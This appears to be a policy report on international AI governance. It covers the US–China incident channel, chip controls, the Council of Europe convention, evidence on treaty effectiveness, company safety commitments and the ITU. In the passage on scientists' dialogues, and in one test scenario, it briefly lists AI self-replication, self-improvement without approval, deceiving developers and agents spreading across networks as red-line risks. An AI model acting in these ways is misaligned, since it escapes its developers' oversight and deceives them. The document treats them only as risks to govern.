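China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Chinese officials chose not to answer, even though the equipment worked. Beijing has sometimes treated answering a call as a concession, whereas Soviet leaders treated calls as a way to avoid war. The military memorandum on crisis communication that the two countries promised in September would be a good place to address this, for example by requiring both sides to acknowledge every message within an hour.

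### What Shenzhen commits each side to

The United States and China appear to have agreed on very little, judging by what their governments have published. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese readout has no equivalent phrase. Because nobody has said what the guardrails are, nobody could currently show that either country had breached them.

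The understanding on military AI has more content, but Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second would affect few operations, since governments rarely launch major operations without a human order. Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua, do not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

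The narrower version would prevent little. It would have allowed the cargo ship operation, for example, because humans ordered it. A person with the authority to call off the operation did so after checking the evidence. A more useful rule would require someone to verify an AI-generated warning against a separate source before forces move. Each military could adopt that rule without showing the other its software.

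### The chip controls and Trump's objections

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best AI chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders had come in. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips. Chinese customs also blocked H200 shipments to about ten Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

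Officials have kept the dispute over chip export controls out of the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the New York agenda excluded them. That probably made the channel possible, since the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling the export controls. But it also removed the main concession Washington could offer. Looser chip controls were among Xi's leading requests in September, and without that concession a Chinese negotiator has little reason to accept intrusive limits.

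Trump has also publicly opposed strong regulation. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). In Shenzhen he again said he would not allow strong regulation. An alert channel is compatible with this position because it doesn't regulate anyone. But a government can only share what it knows, and the American scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. If Trump will not require companies to report incidents to the government, his officials may have nothing to share through the channel.

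### The unofficial channels

People outside government can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to propose. The best-known forum for this on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Its conveners have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University. It held four meetings between October 2023 and July 2025:

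- At Ditchley Park, in England, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers.
- In Venice they called for national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for governments to prepare together for emergencies.
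- In Shanghai they asked developers to show that systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

The incident channel resembles the Venice proposal, and Chinese technical bodies now warn of deception and self-improvement in similar terms. This is weak evidence of influence, because the same scientists had made these arguments in many other places. Personal connections are easier to trace. Xue Lan, the adviser to China's cabinet, took part in the Beijing meeting. At the White House, Xi used much the same language about human control as Bengio had used at the Security Council the day before. But China's own texts had mentioned human control since 2023, so Xi need not have taken it from Bengio.

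Other channels had a more direct role in 2026. Chen reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August meeting between Chinese officials and American participants, including the Asia Society, as something between formal diplomacy and unofficial exchange. Mundie's method suits a proposal that either government might want to disown. The scientists' statements are more useful to a drafter because they contain definitions that experts in both countries have already signed.

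### Whether these two must settle first

Limits on frontier AI depend largely on agreement between the United States and China, because few other countries could build the systems in question. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. American and Soviet negotiators put forward identical drafts in August 1967, and other states then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Those states would have had little to negotiate if the two superpowers had not agreed first. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results from the September talks, but thought a channel for sharing observations would be an important start.

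The argument for expecting little from the talks is that each government sees the other's progress as a danger in itself. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He had earlier said that there would probably be no talks if China were leading, and that the United States would put its own values into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators argue Washington sought the talks because it fears losing its lead, and that they expect more controls whatever China says. Beijing has dismissed the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering.

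Each argument seems right about a different kind of agreement. An alert about a runaway model, or a joint effort to keep powerful systems from terrorists, helps both countries regardless of which is ahead. A limit on capability would preserve the leader's advantage, and the country behind would suspect that this was the aim. The talks can therefore produce useful but limited agreements now. Stronger ones would probably require an incident that frightens both countries or a much closer race. Other governments shouldn't wait for a stronger agreement before they settle on testing methods or incident definitions, which the two powers could later adopt.

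Fudan University researchers point out that trade teams now coordinate the AI talks because they meet often and have a stable line of communication. This is practical, but it exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027. China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. It broke off several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it halted arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The incident channel should have its own staff and offices, which keep operating if the trade negotiators walk out.

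### Telling a working channel from an announcement

Outsiders will rarely see the messages, since secrecy is part of what makes governments willing to send them. They can look for other things:

1. Both governments name the office that answers, and it has technical staff as well as diplomats.
2. They publish the same definition of an incident in English and Chinese, even if the detailed thresholds stay secret.
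3. They announce regular tests, and run at least one exercise with an invented case, such as agents that spread from an American cloud company to a Chinese one.
4. Each government requires its own frontier developers to report to it, with a deadline shorter than the one it has accepted towards the other.
5. The channel keeps working through a bad month, for instance after new chip controls or an arms sale to Taiwan.

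The fifth is the hardest to fake and takes the longest to observe. The first could happen immediately, since naming two offices would require no concession from either leader. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, nearly three months after they agreed to set up the channel.

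## Choosing between binding treaties and voluntary commitments

The United States and China set up their incident channel by announcement, without a treaty. Either can therefore drop it easily, but a treaty would not by itself make the channel work. Drafters also need to consider how exact the wording is, because some treaties are too vague for anyone to break, and a breach of a precise voluntary promise can be obvious to everyone.

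### A three-part test

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties that people tend to conflate when they talk about "hard" and "soft" law. Obligation is how far a text legally binds its parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much power it gives a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

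Legal obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and an agreement can rank high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and human rights, is moderately precise, but its parties showed that they intended no legal duty by ruling out registration with the UN.

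The scales in the paper have between five and eight steps. A shorter version is enough for most drafts:

| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | An unconditional duty in a text meant to bind | A duty with an escape clause, or only to "endeavour" | The text disclaims any legal duty |
| Precision | Only narrow disputes about meaning remain | Parties have broad discretion | Nobody can tell whether conduct complies |
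| Delegation | A court or agency makes binding decisions | A mediator helps, or a body monitors and publishes | The parties bargain among themselves |

A reader can apply the test by noting which property each phrase of a text strengthens or weakens. The example below compares a promise companies made at the Seoul summit with part of Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

| Wording | Property | Reading |
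|---|---|---|
| **Seoul:** companies make "voluntary commitments" | Obligation | Weak: no legal duty |
| "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Precision | Strong: the required action is clear |
| if they cannot keep risks "below the thresholds" | Precision | Weak: each company sets its own thresholds |
| No outside body decides whether a company has crossed one | Delegation | Weak |
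| **Article 16:** "Each Party shall" | Obligation | Strong |
| "adopt or maintain measures" | Precision | Weak: the state picks the measures, and its existing laws may be enough |
| "require, where appropriate, testing" | Obligation and precision | Weaker: the state judges when testing is appropriate |
| "before making them available for first use" | Precision | Strong: it fixes the moment |
| The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose | Delegation | Weak |

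The voluntary promise is more demanding because it could stop a company from building a product, while the treaty article might require only a test that a ministry already runs. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left strictness out of their definition, so a high score on all three scales doesn't show that a rule is strict.

Vague wording does the most harm when delegation is also weak, because each party interprets its own duty. A court can make a vague rule precise over time, as the European courts did with the competition rules in the 1957 Treaty of Rome. Neither the Seoul promise nor Article 16 has a court to clarify its wording.

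Legal obligation still adds something, because a state that breaks a treaty must defend itself in legal terms and cannot simply reply that its interests have changed. However, under the general rule that Abbott and colleagues describe, only a state injured by a breach can complain. If Norway's welfare office harmed people by using an untested AI system, most of them would be in Norway. International courts have let uninjured states sue under some human rights treaties, but the AI convention gives no court power to hear such a case.

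### The Council of Europe convention

The convention's duties depend on who uses an AI system and what for. The treaty text leads to quite different results in five ordinary cases:

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| A welfare ministry, or a contractor acting for it, screens benefit claims | Apply the convention |
| A bank scores loan applicants for its own business | Apply the convention's principles, or take "other appropriate measures" |
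| An intelligence agency analyses phone records to protect national security | Nothing under the convention, though the agency must still respect international law, including human rights |
| An army builds a targeting system | Nothing: national defence is outside the scope |
| A company trains a model that is not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

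For the systems it covers, the convention requires measures on privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. People affected by an AI decision must have enough information to contest it and someone to complain to. Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend certain uses, but it doesn't have to ban any.

The treatment of private companies was a compromise. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted a binding text to cover them. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty handles public and private users to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Council's 46 member states drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Each party must declare how it will deal with companies when it signs or ratifies, and it can change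 its declaration at any time. By late October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had made a declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, so it is not yet known what the other 18 signatories would ask of their companies.

The last three rows of the table cover military use, intelligence work and accidents during development, which are much of what worries people about frontier AI. Article 25 still requires parties to exchange information "as appropriate" about serious risks, including those that arise in research, and the research exemption does not override that duty. Parties could therefore use the convention to share warnings about unreleased models, if they agreed on what to report.

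Each party must have an independent domestic body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance. Each party also reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Council of Europe describes the Conference as the body that determines how far parties are carrying out the convention, but its members represent the governments being assessed, and it can only make recommendations.

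The convention contains no penalty for breaking it. The Conference may restrict the participation of a country that has left the Council of Europe after seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, but this does not penalise breaches of the convention itself. The official commentary is not an authoritative interpretation (Council of Europe, 2024), so it cannot settle disputes over phrases such as "where appropriate". A person harmed by a government's AI system could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the 1950 human rights convention, which already applied before the AI convention.

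The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June, but its overview still listed 20, so a treaty office is a better source for the current number of parties. The convention still needs four ratifications besides the EU's, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, those three must come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

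The EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in September 2024 and completed its approval in April 2026 with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). This took almost 20 months, even though the EU is relying on the AI Act, which it had already passed, to implement the convention. A country that has to write a new law will probably take longer.

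Even if the four missing ratifications all arrived on 10 December 2026, the three-month wait would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April. The first reports would be due by April 2029, almost five years after the Council of Europe adopted the text.

### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties numerically. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.

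The 224 studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They then pooled the results by policy area and treaty features.

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, set out what this showed:

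- Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.
- Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results. It means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.
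- Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, though the evidence for this was only suggestive.
- Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. The researchers suggest that governments may learn new norms from one another while they negotiate.

The Council of Europe convention looks weak by these results because it relies on oversight and reporting and has no penalties. Poirier and Hoffman think future treaties of this kind, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort.

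There are good reasons to be less pessimistic than that. States choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from other countries in ways that a study cannot fully correct for. The researchers linked joining the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. That would explain the link even if the treaty did not cause the bad conduct. Almost every country has also joined that convention, so there are few non-members to compare with its members.

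A Z-statistic also mixes the size of an effect with how certain researchers are about it. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, and another cuts it by 1%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Both have a Z-statistic of 2, although the first reduction is twenty times as large. A treaty with no measurable effect may still have worked. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have had too little rigorous study, and they could analyse only 53 of more than 250,000.

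Averages can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call arguably the most successful environmental treaty in history. Its success is still consistent with the finding on enforcement, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out.

The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a comparison by enforcement mechanism. This supports the finding, because the researchers did not go looking for a pattern afterwards. But the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement along with fines. States also do not add penalties to treaties at random, and may accept them mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. Adding a fine to a treaty that states intend to ignore might only persuade them not to ratify it.

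The evidence suggests that drafters are unlikely to make an agreement effective just by making it binding, and that a duty to report does not replace consequences for noncompliance. The finding about signature is harder to use, because what a government learns in negotiations can be lost when it leaves office. The United States signed the AI convention in September 2024, and less than five months later a new president revoked the country's main executive order on AI.

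### What companies did with their promises

Studies of voluntary commitments on AI mostly measure what companies publish. The 16 companies that signed at Seoul had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories was among them.

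*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify what capability would make the company pause development, although defining intolerable risk was the main point of the Seoul promise.

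The marks are low partly because they reflect a demanding standard that the companies never agreed to meet. They also measure the quality of the written frameworks, not how faithfully companies follow them.

The G7's Hiroshima scheme collected reports from organisations but did not grade them. The OECD's analysis of the first 20 submissions, published in September 2025, found that larger technology firms generally had more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole. The code of conduct asks for technical tools, such as watermarks, to identify AI-generated content, but few organisations beyond some large firms used them. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because the code has no list of companies that promised to follow it. The 20 organisations chose to report, and they are probably more careful than those that did not.

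In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the Biden White House. The closest thing to an audit of such commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

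| | Seoul frameworks | Hiroshima reports | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12 frameworks, from 20 signatories | 20 organisations that chose to report | 16 companies |
| Method | 65 criteria from risk management | Summary of answers, without scores | Scoring scheme for eight commitments |
| Result | 8% to 35% | Larger firms generally more advanced | Average just over 50% |
| What it can't show | Whether a company follows its framework | Whether the answers are true | What a company does but doesn't publish |

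A security score of zero means only that a company published nothing relevant. The company may have excellent security and withhold the details because they could help thieves. The Seoul text allows signatories to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, as long as they share more with trusted parties such as their own governments. An outside reader cannot distinguish a company that uses this exception properly from one that has nothing to disclose. Someone with access to the company would have to check, and neither Seoul nor Hiroshima gives anyone the right to do so.

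Two events from 2025 show how much room the wording of the Seoul commitments leaves companies. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published the first summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, while Google defended its testing and reporting as transparent. No one had the authority to decide who was right. In April, OpenAI revised its framework to let itself relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A treaty lawyer would call this an escape clause, but OpenAI wrote it after making its commitments and would itself judge when to use it.

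### When each form suits

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that governments often choose soft forms for good reasons. A voluntary text suits a problem that nobody yet understands well enough to write a rule for. In 2024 no one could have specified what a frontier safety framework should contain. The Seoul summit asked companies to try, which gave regulators a dozen examples to compare. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In terms of the three-part test, the law turned a weak obligation into a strong one and gave the state's attorney general the power to enforce it.

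A voluntary commitment is also enough when the parties benefit from complying anyway. If Japan and Britain use the same format for incident reports, neither benefits from secretly switching to another. A voluntary commitment may also be all a government can deliver. To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but the president can announce a voluntary accord with technology companies without a Senate vote.

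A binding agreement is worth the time it takes to negotiate when a party could gain by secretly breaking a commitment that others must rely on for years. Limits on frontier AI are the clearest case, and the draft treaties that would cap development are binding for this reason. They also need precise terms and outside checks, since a vague cap would let each country decide that its own project was allowed.

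Drafters can start with a general agreement and add stricter ones later. In 1985, countries signed a binding convention to protect the ozone layer, with mostly general commitments much like those in the AI convention. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set exact limits on named chemicals. The AI convention's preamble allows for further instruments of this kind. A separate protocol would bind only the states that joined it, whereas an amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

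States could also divide a single text, making a few lasting duties binding, such as reporting serious incidents and admitting independent testers, and putting the technical details in an annex that a committee can update. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedules for listed chemicals without ratifying the treaty again. AI changes faster than refrigerants, so a treaty that had to be ratified again for every new type of model could not keep up.

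### How each form fails

A treaty can keep attracting signatures while it is failing. Three more states signed the Council of Europe convention between January and October 2026, while only the EU ratified it. Each new signature makes news, but a better test of commitment is whether signatories have sent a ratification bill to their parliaments. A government that hasn't done so two years after signing probably wanted the credit for signing more than it wanted the treaty.

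Ratification can also mean little if the only states that ratify are those that already comply. One test is to ask which law, budget or official duty each new party changed in order to join. Once parties start reporting, their reports should describe cases in which an overseer stopped or altered an AI system. A report that only lists laws passed before the treaty existed suggests that the treaty has had no effect.

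Voluntary commitments fail less visibly than treaties because no treaty office tracks them. A company may still be working on its safety framework after the deadline, or publish safety results only after customers have the model. The most telling sign of failure is a company loosening its framework shortly before releasing a system that would have violated the old version. A host government can make these failures easier to see by publishing who promised what and by when, and by asking companies to give public notice, say 60 days, before weakening a commitment. It can also ask them to let an independent evaluator compare their internal records with what they publish, and any company that refuses is at least easy to identify.

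## Whether "AI for good" bodies can bind states or change what they do

Several international bodies put more effort into spreading AI than into restraining it. Their programme, usually called "AI for good", consists of using AI for development goals such as better health care and disaster warnings, teaching people to use and regulate AI, and writing technical standards. WAICO plans similar work, but two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, began years earlier. The ITU also administers radio treaties that nearly every country follows, which raises the question of whether it could do the same for AI.

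### The summit and its governance day

The ITU, in Geneva, has 194 member states. Companies and universities can join its technical work but have no vote. The ITU held the first AI for Good summit in 2017, and more than 50 UN partners now support the programme, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). In Lesotho, for example, the ITU and the UN's food agency are setting up an open-source AI service that advises small farmers. ITU staff are also training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use a map of the places that mobile disaster alerts can't reach.

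The 2026 summit and a related forum on digital development drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

The organisers added a day on governance in 2024. After the 2025 session, its co-chairs set out ten points in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Majed Al Mesmar heads the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator, and Anne Bouverot was France's special envoy for AI. They wanted governments to move from principles to practice, give every country a say, help poorer countries build skills, limit AI's use of energy and water, and develop standards and audit methods.

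Seven of the ten points contain the word "should", but none gives a named body a task or a deadline. The ninth point, on compute and large models, comes closest to frontier AI but contains no request. Al Mesmar and Bouverot wrote only that governing them "becomes more important" as models grow more capable. They presented the text as their own vision, so no government had to accept it.

The ITU suggested in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the statement could be useful to the UN's Global Dialogue, which met alongside the 2026 summit. The Dialogue's co-chairs picked up the statement's themes of inclusion and skills, but not its point about governing compute.

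### Which ITU texts bind

| ITU text | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | Binding | The ITU's structure and powers, and members' basic duties |
| Radio Regulations | Binding | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | Binding, but in two versions | Phone and data services that cross borders |
| Conference resolutions, such as Resolution 214 on AI | Instruct the ITU's staff and mostly invite members to act | The ITU's own work |
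| Recommendations | Voluntary | Technical specifications |
| Opinions of its policy forum | None | Shared views on policy |

Nearly all the ITU's work on AI falls in the last three rows. It has more than 470 AI standards and related publications, some of them unfinished. In 2026 its policy forum in Nassau adopted five Opinions, which IT-Online (2026) describes as non-binding. A voluntary text can still have a large effect. Almost every smartphone can play video compressed to H.264, a standard the ITU developed with two other bodies, because a phone that couldn't would be hard to sell.

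Revising a binding treaty can split its members, as happened with the International Telecommunication Regulations. When states revised the 1988 version in Dubai in 2012, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new text did so. The United States, Britain and most of Europe stayed out because they feared that governments would use new wording on network security and bulk messages, and a resolution on the internet, to justify controlling content. Some countries now apply the 2012 version and others the 1988 one.

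An expert group met six times between October 2023 and January 2026 to review the treaty. Some members wanted to revise it to cover newer subjects, including AI. Others saw a "fundamental incompatibility" between an inflexible treaty and fast-moving technology, according to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). Members also disagreed about whether anyone uses the treaty. A survey of operators in one region found none that did, while a survey in another region found operators that cited it in their contracts. The group considered options ranging from dropping the discussion to calling a new treaty conference, but reached no consensus.

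Rules on AI would be difficult to fit into the International Telecommunication Regulations, partly because they would need amending often. Members have described the treaty as a set of high-level principles that "should not require frequent amendment", according to the ITU's *Periodic review of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2022).

### Why states obey the radio rules

Suppose two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency near their border, and listeners on both sides hear noise. If one station moves to a free frequency, people can hear both, and neither country gains by returning to a shared frequency. Countries therefore follow rules about who uses which frequency most of the time, without anyone having to enforce them.

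The Radio Regulations turn this shared interest into a procedure:

1. A country tells the ITU which frequency, and for a satellite which orbit, it plans to use.
2. The ITU publishes the plan, and countries whose stations might suffer interference can object.
3. The countries concerned work out the technical details between them.
4. The ITU records the result in a master register. Later users must then avoid interfering with the registered station.

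The register is valuable to the countries that follow the rules, because a satellite operator that launches without an entry has no protected claim to its frequencies, and investors dislike that. A country that files a plan must also put it into use, normally within seven years for a satellite, or lose its place.

Governments that dislike global rules still take part in the conferences that revise the Radio Regulations. The next one will meet in Shanghai in 2027. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on American strategy for it in March 2026, where Calabrese gave evidence, published as *U.S. Leadership at the World Radiocommunication Conference 2027* (2026). One reason for the United States to take part is that its satellite companies need frequencies that other countries will respect.

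The system works badly when a country wants to cause interference. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop disrupting European satellites, after finding that the signals appeared to come from Russian territory. European governments were still complaining about Russian jamming a year later. The Board cannot fine anyone, and the ITU's Constitution lets members run their military radio installations as they wish, although they should try to avoid harmful interference.

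AI has only a partial equivalent:

| | Radio interference | AI agents that disrupt foreign networks | A race to build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers first | Both stations | Usually the country that owns the network | Perhaps nobody until a serious accident |
| Can others find the source? | Usually, with direction-finding equipment | Sometimes, if the agent carries a reliable identity | Only with access to data centres or good intelligence |
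| What a rule-breaker loses | Its own clear signal | Often nothing | Often nothing, and it may gain a lead |

Agents are the more promising case for the ITU. One of its study groups is working on security and identity standards for them. If networks blocked agents without proof of who was responsible for them, developers would have a reason to comply, much as satellite operators have a reason to register. But companies may settle such standards first. Without help from a UN agency, Anthropic published a protocol in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google had both backed it by the following April.

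Developers of frontier AI would have no similar incentive to hold back. A model works just as well when a rival trains another, so a country that breaks a limit does not immediately damage its own system.

### What the Doha conference decided

The ITU's members met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 for the plenipotentiary conference, their highest decision-making meeting, held every four years. The conference can amend the ITU's Constitution and Convention, according to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2026). In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States argued that members should leave both unchanged because they could change the ITU's direction more easily through resolutions.

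The American delegation proposed rewriting Resolution 214, the ITU's main text on AI, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The proposal dismayed Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, who described it in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* a week before the conference. He described the other five proposals, including a joint text from China, India and Vietnam, as modest.

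The United States had helped create the resolution it now wanted to rewrite. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of the two drafts behind it. Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed another resolution, on the ITU's AI standards. In Doha, the United States also proposed making the ITU's handling of satellite filings more predictable and efficient, so it evidently still wanted an effective ITU, but only for radio and networks.

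Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Delegates can have practical reasons for not signing, so the 21 attending members that did not sign are weak evidence of opposition.

On AI, members agreed that the ITU should promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists this among the conference's priorities. The wording keeps the term "AI" but does not mention governance, regulation or ethics. It looks like a compromise in which Washington failed to change the term but narrowed the subject. This can't be confirmed from a public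 summary, which could leave out a disputed clause.

The ITU has not publicly explained what members decided about the telecommunication treaty. Some had proposed new negotiations, others an end to the reviews, and a group of African countries filed an amendment two days before the conference opened (CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*). The treaty's text did not change in Doha, because under the ITU's Constitution only a separate world conference can revise it. Russia and several of its neighbours want one, possibly alongside the ITU's standards assembly in 2028. The 1988 and 2012 texts both remain in force until such a conference produces a new version.

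The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day but restricted access to authorised users. A ministry can ask its own delegation for a copy, then check Resolution 214 to see whether ITU staff may still help a country write AI rules and Resolution 146 to see whether members have called a treaty conference.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A government can write a standard into law or make it a condition of a licence that companies need. It can also buy only from suppliers that meet the standard, though companies that don't want the contract can still ignore it. States can make a technical Recommendation binding by referring to it in the Radio Regulations. Trade rules work less directly, and the best example is a dispute about tinned fish.

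1. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, adopted a voluntary standard for tinned sardines. It allowed producers to sell several species under that name if the label identified the kind.
2. EU law reserved the name for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly around Europe.
3. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995 required members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards. They could depart from a standard only if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.
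4. Peru, which tins a Pacific species, complained in 2001. The WTO's judges ruled in its favour the next year, and held that the standard counted even if Codex had not adopted it by consensus.
5. In 2003 the EU changed its law to let producers sell other species as sardines, with the scientific name on the label.

The EU's duty to follow the Codex standard came from a different treaty, which the EU had already accepted. Nobody had obliged the EU to follow the standard when it was written.

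An AI standard could follow the same path. If the ITU adopted a security test for AI in network equipment and Brazil then required a different one, a country whose exporters had passed the ITU's test could make Peru's argument. But the agreement covers goods, and companies sell much of their AI as an online service. Brazil could also say that national security required its own test. And the WTO's appeal judges stopped taking new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments, so a country that loses can stall by appealing.

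The sardine ruling should also worry anyone who wants strict AI rules. Trade law can make a government justify a rule that differs from the international standard, but it can't make a government regulate. If companies secure a weak standard, exporters can use it against a country with a tougher law.

It therefore matters who takes part in drafting the standards. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's proposed standards for facial recognition, and that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Many of these countries lack the specialists to write their own, so an ITU standard can have the most influence in countries that had little part in drafting it.

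### UNESCO's Recommendation and its country assessments

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is more specific than most such texts. The members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not normally hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

The Recommendation does not bind states to follow these principles. UNESCO's constitution requires members only to put each recommendation before their national authorities, normally within a year, and to report on what they have done. China joined the consensus on the Recommendation but has kept its extensive surveillance systems.

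UNESCO has tried to put the text into practice through readiness assessments. Local experts complete a long questionnaire on a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. They consult officials, companies and civil society groups, and then publish recommendations. Dozens of countries have started or finished an assessment.

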